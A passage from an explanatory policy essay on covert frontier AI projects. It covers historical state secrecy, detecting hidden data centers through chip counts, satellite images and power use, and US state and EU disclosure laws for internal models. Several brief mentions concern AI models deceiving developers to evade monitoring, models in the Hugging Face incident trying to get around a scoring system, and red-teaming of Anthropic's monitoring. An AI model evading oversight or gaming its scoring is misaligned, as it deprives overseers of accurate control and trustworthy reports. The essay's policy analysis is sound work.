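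Senior politicians could also be unaware of secret programmes. Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, and he believed the KGB and the military had lied to him about its cause. A minister's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence that a government has no secret project.

Because of the deception, other countries relied for years on a treaty that one of its main sponsors was breaking on a huge scale. It was also hard for a country to prove that it was complying. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and invited Soviet officials to visit a converted site, but Soviet scientists still heard from their superiors that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg writes that the FBI and the US Army had themselves used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme continued, though he found no evidence that this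 influenced Soviet policy.

Much about the Soviet biological weapons programme is still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that most of what we know comes from former Biopreparat staff, who weren't cleared to know about top-level decisions. The main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote.

### How well the comparison fits AI

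People who want a big government AI project often call it a "Manhattan Project for AI". AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) looks at what that would involve. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and staff at Los Alamos lived on site, largely cut off from the outside world. Today's best AI researchers mostly work for companies that would compete to keep them. By one measure, nearly half of them are originally from China, which could make it hard to get them security clearances. If a government recruited hundreds of well-known researchers, their colleagues would notice.

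But a government might not need to move anyone. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the most advanced models. The DES team is an even better precedent, because its members worked for an ordinary company on a commercial product and kept a secret for the government for 18 years. The companies that told the NSA in 2026 about weaknesses in current encryption are in a similar position. So a separate state laboratory is less likely because frontier AI talent works in industry, but a secret arrangement between a state and a company is no less likely.

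Training a frontier model also takes a lot of chips and electricity, which outsiders can look for. An algorithm is much easier to hide. Cocks took less than an hour to work out his method, and it fits on a page. If a secret algorithm cut the computing power needed for training by three-quarters, the project could use a data center a quarter of the size, and anyone who judged the model by its chips would underestimate it.

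Such an algorithm might not stay secret for long. Outsiders published the methods behind the two code secrets after about three and a half years and about 16 years, and far more people now work on AI than worked on cryptography then. Open-weight models also lag only briefly behind closed ones in cyber abilities, which suggests that most technical leads in AI will be short, although a rival can match a result without finding the same algorithm. A project can still do a lot with a lead of months, and rediscovery may not expose the project. For example, the MIT researchers who published in 1977 did not know about GCHQ's earlier work.

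Using a secret technology can also reveal it, as happened with the atomic bomb, and rivals can learn from a released model's answers. But a government could restrict a model to its own analysts. Britain read German messages throughout the Second World War and kept the codebreakers' work secret until the 1970s.

### The secrets nobody can count

As with hidden models at AI companies, we can count only the secrets that have come out. This also makes secrecy look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose governments started ten secret projects in 1975, and five stayed secret for 10 years while the other five will stay secret for 100. A historian today would know about only the first five and conclude that secrets last 10 years, when the true average is 55.

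The record is also biased in the other direction, because secrets that leaked within a month get little attention. The famous cases are secrets that lasted surprisingly long and then came out. They show that states can hide important discoveries for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how often states succeed or how likely it is that one is hiding a frontier model now.

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography shows how easily a list of secret breakthroughs can miss one. The discovery became public because the agency decided to announce it, not through a defector or an accident. A list made in 1996 would have left it out. After the announcement, Schneier pointed out that outsiders still didn't know whether the NSA had also invented the technique independently.

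## Searching for covert projects through chips, power and satellite images

Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips. Outsiders can look for evidence of the chip production, power supply and construction even when a developer announces nothing, whereas a secret algorithm leaves little to look for. The chance of finding a project depends mostly on its size.

### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and their most important parts, so analysts can estimate how many exist and then try to work out who bought them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were categorized as Chinese and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten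 think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world total. The final million is a rough judgment, which Koopmanschap and Barten use as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. For comparison, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the data center with the most computing power in its database, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest hidden cluster, if there is one, is likely to be much smaller than a million H100-equivalents, because the untraced chips probably have many owners.

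However, a covert project wouldn't have to use untraced chips. A government could make a secret arrangement with a company whose chips are all in the records, much as the NSA did with IBM's cipher designers. You can know who owns a chip without knowing what it is running, or even who is using it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese customers can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers this year.

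Sales records also fail when chips end up with someone other than the stated buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on indictments and press reports about missing chips, and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

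The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators knew of 200,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%.

Inspections can reveal some discrepancies in chip counts. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the other processors are. American authorities have also put location trackers in some shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited by Gizmodo.

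Much of the known smuggling looks like ordinary commerce. Sellers told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips, occasionally a couple of thousand. But the largest alleged case, in which US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro, involved chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, enough for a serious AI project if they all reached one buyer.

Even a fairly good estimate of a country's total computing power can't rule out a covert project. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but considers a tight range impossible. A 10% error would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as in a 100,000-chip cluster.

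### Looking from space

Analysts can learn a lot about a data center from satellite images once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes images of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. An image from June 2025 showed colored smears on some of the cooling fans of a finished building. Moving blades cause these smears, so the building was probably operating. In March 2026 water vapor was visible above its cooling towers, while a second building still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside.

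To estimate the site's computing power, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. The cooling equipment on four buildings, three of them already operating, could support about 286 MW, reasonably close to the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Epoch AI concluded that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2.

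Satellite images can't show which type of chip a site uses, and the type greatly affects how much computing power the site gets from its electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger needs about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW. A site with 100 MW for its chips could therefore have anywhere from about 48,000 to about 118,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips its owner could get.

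Images don't show who uses a data center either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but identifies ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

Satellites are better for checking what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel seems to have been only nearly complete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its announcement made the project sound months further along than it was.

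Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may not be feasible even for very large data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. But Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW. Their evidence is an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above that size in its test and missed all four below it.

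Both could be right, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. If a country has 100,000 large buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have to check 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a single secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis.

Public databases of data centers provide little evidence about whether anyone could find a secret site. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centers in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and a covert project would try to stay out of all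 of these.

### Electricity and the size of a site

A data center uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but it would still have to work out what was causing it, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW worldwide.

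Outsiders usually need the utility's help to learn how much power a substation can supply, and a foreign government can refuse that help. In Memphis, the local utility published the capacities of two substations serving xAI's first Colossus data center. An analyst could then correctly guess from a third substation's similar size that it would provide about 150 MW.

All these methods work less well on smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments, using their rule of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

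| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders might notice | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with a lot of cooling equipment | Hard to hide, but they can't completely rule out a hidden one |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size | Good if nobody is hiding it, uncertain if someone is |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
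| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing distinctive | Close to none from appearance or power use |

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they know little about how well deliberate hiding works. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

### Tracking chips under an agreement

Several studies examine how countries could check that others were obeying an agreement to limit AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on tracking chips rather than finding secret data centers, because few companies make the chips. Technical advances will also let developers train one model across many sites, so finding any single site would reveal less. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks workable checks are possible, but expects severe political obstacles to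 detailed rules for small mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main ways to check compliance. Three rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements. The monitoring technology still needs a lot of research, but countries could start whistleblower programs and interviews much sooner.

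An agreement would make chips much easier to find, because governments could demand customer records and send inspectors. Nobody has these powers over the whole world today. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips unfound.

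### People who talk

Human sources can reveal a site's purpose, which satellite images can't. In September 2026, people familiar with DeepSeek's plans said it intended to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it was building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). They also said DeepSeek would use the chips to answer users' requests and had no current plans to train models on them.

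Secret government purchases can come out the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) cited current and former officials who said the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips. The spy agencies reportedly need the chips to make full use of the latest AI models, which sounds more like running companies' models than training their own. But $9 billion buys a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the whole VNET site, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, cost $8.4 billion. If the agencies trained a model, outsiders would find it hard to tell.

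Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. It also depends on how much each person knows. Most staff at the Soviet virus institute could have reported little more than suspicions. Another possible clue is that specialists stop publishing, as American physicists did during the war.

### What 100,000 chips can do

Scher and Thiergart estimate that running 100,000 H100 chips takes about 130 MW of power. The chips use about half of this, and the servers, network and cooling equipment use the rest.

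According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Developers often train with more precise 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed to about 9.9 × 10^14. Suppose the chips average 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is three times the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law on frontier AI, which the project would pass after about a month. It is also roughly 15 times the usual estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023.

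The most prominent developers no longer publish compute figures for their newest models, but their data centers give some idea of how much compute they could use. At the same 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 11 times as many as the hypothetical project with 100,000 H100s. That project could therefore train a very capable model, but not one as large as a leading company could.

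The total also depends on how long the chips run. About 8,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in a year, and they would need about 10 MW of power by Scher and Thiergart's figure. A cluster that could train a model covered by California's law in a year would therefore be close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. However, a model trained that slowly might be out of date by the time it was finished.

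### Why compute is a loose guide to capability

The number of chips limits how many operations a developer can perform, but some developers get much more out of each operation than others. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months. At that pace, a 16-fold increase takes 28 months, so we might expect Chinese models to be about two years behind if compute were all that mattered.

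The Institute for Progress thinks part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A covert project could also build on other people's work by starting from an open-weight model, which would save most of the cost of training one from scratch. As with a secret algorithm, an outsider who looked only at the project's chips would then underestimate its capabilities.

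The guess could also be too high. A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and a secret team can't easily get advice from experts elsewhere. The developer might also use most of its chips to run a finished model, as DeepSeek reportedly plans to do in Inner Mongolia. Finding a large secret data center would be good evidence of a serious project, but not of a model better than the ones companies sell.

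### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing should make a covert project seem less likely, but how much less depends on how good the search was. Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert project, so that out of 1,000 such countries, 100 would have one.

- If a search finds 80% of projects, it misses 20 of the 100. Together with the 900 countries that have no project, 920 searches find nothing. The chance that one of these countries has a project is 20 in 920, or about 2%.
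- If a search finds only 30% of projects, it misses 70. The chance is then 70 in 970, or about 7%.

In general, if p is the initial probability that a project exists and d is the chance that a search would find it, the probability after a search finds nothing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). This assumes that the search never mistakes something else for a project. The 10% is only for illustration, and nobody has measured d for real searches.

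Several weak searches can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 30% chance of finding a covert project, it takes five independent searches to do slightly better than a single search with an 80% chance. But five groups studying similar satellite images are not independent, because they would all miss a project that doesn't show up in such images. We would learn very little from the fifth group's failure, and more from a search of chip sales or interviews with former staff.

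A failed search should also shift our concern toward small projects, because it is much stronger evidence against large ones. Suppose the initial 10% consists of a 5% chance of a large project (say, 100,000 chips), which the search would find 80% of the time, and a 5% chance of a small one (say, 5,000 chips), which it would find 10% of the time. After the search fails, the chance of a large project is about 1%, but the chance of a small one is still nearly 5%.

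### The suspicion about Beijing Military City

Beijing Military City is a new high-security complex in southwest Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times reported signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the complex could also hold a huge secret data center. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He points out that the site has room to expand, a lake that could help with cooling, and an official purpose that explains the heavy security.

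Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, also writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He bases this on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. Outsiders have seen a very large military site and signs of digging, but they haven't seen AI chips, data center cooling equipment or anything else that would distinguish an AI project from a command center.

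The features Webster lists are weak evidence because a command center would probably have most of them even without a data center underneath, since it would need space and tight security. His review is also a weak search, probably closer to the 30% example than the 80% one, because satellites can't see underground. If you started with a 2% chance that this site was hiding an AI project, a search with a 30% chance of finding it would lower that only to about 1.4% if it found nothing.

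Webster rightly adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence, so his review is not very reassuring. But finding nothing can't count as evidence of a secret project, because then no search result could make one less likely.

China's shortage of chips is a better reason to doubt that a very large hidden cluster exists. ServerNews cites Epoch AI's estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia supplies. DeepSeek's schedule for its 160,000 chips depends on how fast Huawei can make them. A secret cluster of that size would take many chips away from companies that badly want them, and people in the industry might notice. But smuggled chips could make up some of the shortfall, so the shortage doesn't rule out such a cluster.

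## What the law makes developers reveal, and to whom

Satellite images and sales records help outsiders find out what developers haven't told them, but the law can also require developers to disclose information. California has required frontier AI companies to do so since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will start on January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. All four sets of rules apply mainly to companies, and regulators learn more from them than the public does.

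### Four sets of rules

AGORA, an archive of AI laws, gives the text of California's law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use much of the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since companies with the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

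The EU's AI Act sets the basic duties for developers in Europe, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

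| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
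| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each model they release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report; framework and audits start in 2028 | A summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What the regulator gets in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | The full framework, a detailed report on each model, incident reports |
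| Whether internal models count | Yes, but not for the public report on each model | The same | The same | Probably, once the company puts them to use |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No provisions | Protection for safety staff, and some for all employees | The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |
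| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The revenue test in the American laws exempts companies without revenue from some disclosure rules, however much compute they use to train a model. If a startup raises $10 billion from investors and trains a model far above the compute threshold but never sells anything, it doesn't have to publish a framework or send the state summaries about internal use. It must still report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the laws' civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

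### What the public learns

A large developer's framework describes how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Because the framework describes procedures, it can be complete without including any test scores.

The report on each released model comes closer to disclosing capabilities. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. "Catastrophic risk" means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or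 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish how good its model is at mathematics or AI research unless its own framework links that ability to one of these risks.

The report is due when a developer lets a third party use the model, even just a small group of customers, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Some customers were trying Claude Mythos at least 12 days before Anthropic published its system card. The exception would cover this if they were mainly evaluating the model.

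Under the state laws, developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This description comes from the company that made the redactions, unlike the similar warning METR gave its readers about Anthropic's redactions.

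All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, which disclosure theory predicts developers will exaggerate or understate. But a $1 million fine might be minor to a large company, and someone would still have to discover that the statement was false.

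### What only the regulator learns

California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the regulator's agreement in New York. Freedom of information laws don't apply to these summaries, and officials must limit access to people with authorization or a need to know.

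Late changes to California's SB 53 removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The changes also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Incident reports are confidential too. The public will see only anonymized, combined information from them in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies are large enough to matter, officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

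The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, only if it leads to death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. One category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or other controls. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

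By these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The deception category might apply, because the models were trying to get around a system that scored them, but OpenAI could argue that the incident didn't show a higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, California wouldn't have to publish it.

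The EU code covers more incidents, including two kinds that need not involve an injury. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

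A short deadline helps only if the company recognizes the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The statutes don't make clear whose knowledge counts, which would have mattered at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who can speak up, and to whom

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general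 whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not list outside safety groups or newspapers as recipients. Its protections would therefore probably not cover an employee who gave METR confidential information without permission, however serious the danger, but they might if the employee gave it to the attorney general. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows why the list matters. METR may understand a worrying test result much better than a state lawyer does.

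California's law already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine writes that Illinois goes beyond California by requiring this. A more important difference is that the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. The amendment protects any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, and it does not specify a recipient. A court might read this as covering reports to outsiders, but only about violations of the law, not about dangers that the law permits.

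Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protections and outside audits, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### One model in three hands

To see how the exemptions work, suppose a developer trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips could do in 90 days. The model is extremely good at breaking into computer systems, and the developer uses it only internally.

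If a large California company built the model, it must explain in its published framework how it handles the risks of internal use. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks, and the law protects its safety staff if they report a danger. But the company doesn't have to publish a report on this model until it lets a third party use the model, so the public may not know that the model exists.

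The company might then supply a version to a US defense agency. That would normally count as deployment and require a public report. But SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so a contract that required secrecy could override the duty to report.

If the defense agency trained the model itself, it would not have to disclose anything to the states. New York and Illinois apply their laws only to nongovernmental people and organisations, and all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. States also have little power to regulate federal agencies.

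Europe's exemption depends on what the system is for. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the AI Act's wording, which excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved, so a private contractor can benefit as much as an army. The word "exclusively" means that a company can't exempt a commercial system by also selling it to soldiers. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, so the status of a system used by both spies and police would be uncertain.

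A government's covert project would be exempt for the same reasons as the defense agency's model. If a private company ran the project in secret and without a government contract, all the usual duties would apply, but officials wouldn't know it was breaking them. In the Senate-passed version of the Illinois law, the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. That adds up to $365,000 a year, a small sum for anyone who can afford 100,000 chips.

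Some laws also exempt research. New York exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. California has no such exemption for universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Commission says the EU exempts research and development before a model's release. An AI company could try to describe almost any internal use of a model as research on its next one.

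### Three gaps in the rules on internal models

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, published before Illinois passed its law, identifies three reasons why internal models can escape oversight.

One problem is that the laws don't make clear which internal uses they cover. California and New York require a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could give a model to 50 researchers for six months and still call it a trial. In Europe, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development shouldn't qualify as scientific research, but their argument is untested.

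They also rely on Recital 97, which guides interpretation of the AI Act. It treats a company that builds its model into a system and puts that system to use as having placed the model on the market. But it excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that designs the company's next product seems essential to providing it, while one that only organizes staff records probably isn't.

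The difference matters because the EU code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. For models that companies keep internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mostly high-level descriptions of procedures. But if their reading of Recital 97 is right, companies arguably have to submit detailed reports on many internal models too.

The timing of assessments creates another gap. Companies can change an internal model every day, since no customers depend on it staying the same. If a company improves a model by 1% each working day and considers each change too small to report, the model will be 82% better after 60 working days, or about one quarter. Under the EU code, companies should reassess a model after a material change, but they largely decide what is material. California and New York require quarterly summaries, but these would show the change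 only if the company had reassessed the model and chose to mention the change.

Regulators don't know what to ask for, which is the hardest gap to close. Kwon and Casper illustrate this problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But officials would first have to learn that a developer had a model worth examining, and the bill's main penalty would apply only when a developer released a model without complying. New York and Illinois make large developers register, which identifies the companies but not their models. California has no register.

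Illinois's audit requirement partly addresses the lack of independent checks. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. They can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and check whether the company sent its summaries about internal use. However, the auditor checks compliance with the law and doesn't have to measure what any model can do. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the law appears to entitle even the state to only a redacted copy.

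California might have been the first to require audits. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required them annually from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

### Disclosure by subpoena

A regulator can also demand documents from a company it suspects of breaking the law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

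With a subpoena, the agency can get much more information than the state laws require developers to disclose, because it decides what to ask for and can obtain original documents instead of a summary. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But subpoenas are most useful after an incident has become public, as several did in the summer of 2026, because an agency can't subpoena records of a project it doesn't know about. The public may also learn little from the documents unless the investigation leads to a case or a settlement.

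### What a report on internal models could contain

The state laws require summaries of internal risks but don't list the facts those summaries should include. Charnock and colleagues propose a list, and for each kind of disclosure they describe the harm it could do and a way to limit that harm.

| Subject | Examples of what developers would disclose | Main risks | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
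| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy or speed up to match it | Broad or normalized figures; a short delay before publication |
| Use | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals copy the company's methods; weak oversight attracts criticism | A general public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
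| Safeguards | How staff monitor models; whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring | Thieves, attackers or the models themselves learn how to get around it | Redacted public versions; secure transfer of details |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Embarrassment; companies use weaker rivals to excuse their own practices | Confidential reviews |

There is some evidence that safeguards become stronger when developers share details of them with outsiders. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could then fix them, whereas publishing them might have helped an attacker.

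For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the second directly compares internal and public models, and it requires only a broad description, so a company could answer that its internal model was "somewhat better at coding". Scores for its best internal and public models on the same hard test would be more informative and reveal little about its methods. The test would have to be new, since the best models may already score close to the maximum on the two benchmarks the paper suggests.

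Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Acharya and Delaney's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had also called for regular reports on internal models, together with outside evaluations or an oversight body. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues that would require an update whenever a change undermined the company's published safety case, its argument that the model is safe enough. A big jump in capability would require a long report, while a company whose risks hadn't changed could mostly reaffirm its last one. This would save a lot of paperwork, but the company would again decide whether a change was big enough to matter. Keeping the 90-day deadline as well would limit how long the company could go without reporting.

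### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to keep a test score from a regulator who has to protect it, though it is the usual objection to disclosure and the one Anthropic raised about METR's study. But confidential filing creates a new target for thieves, because reports about the most dangerous internal models would accumulate in a few government offices. Short summaries limit the damage from a theft but make it harder for the regulator to check anything.

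Cost seems to be a less serious concern for large companies. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. After that, it could reuse tests and safety documents it already produces. Compliance also costs less because the three state laws are similar, and each lets companies meet some of its requirements by following an equivalent federal rule if the state recognizes one. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, so not all of the largest developers consider such laws too burdensome.

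A more troubling objection is that mandatory disclosure could discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that has to report the results of any assessment can avoid bad news by doing fewer. In Dye's terms, a badly designed law could increase the number of companies that have nothing to disclose. The state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises a test must run it. But each company writes its own framework and can promise less. Requiring a minimum set of tests for internal models would fix this better than requiring more detailed summaries of whatever tests companies choose to run.
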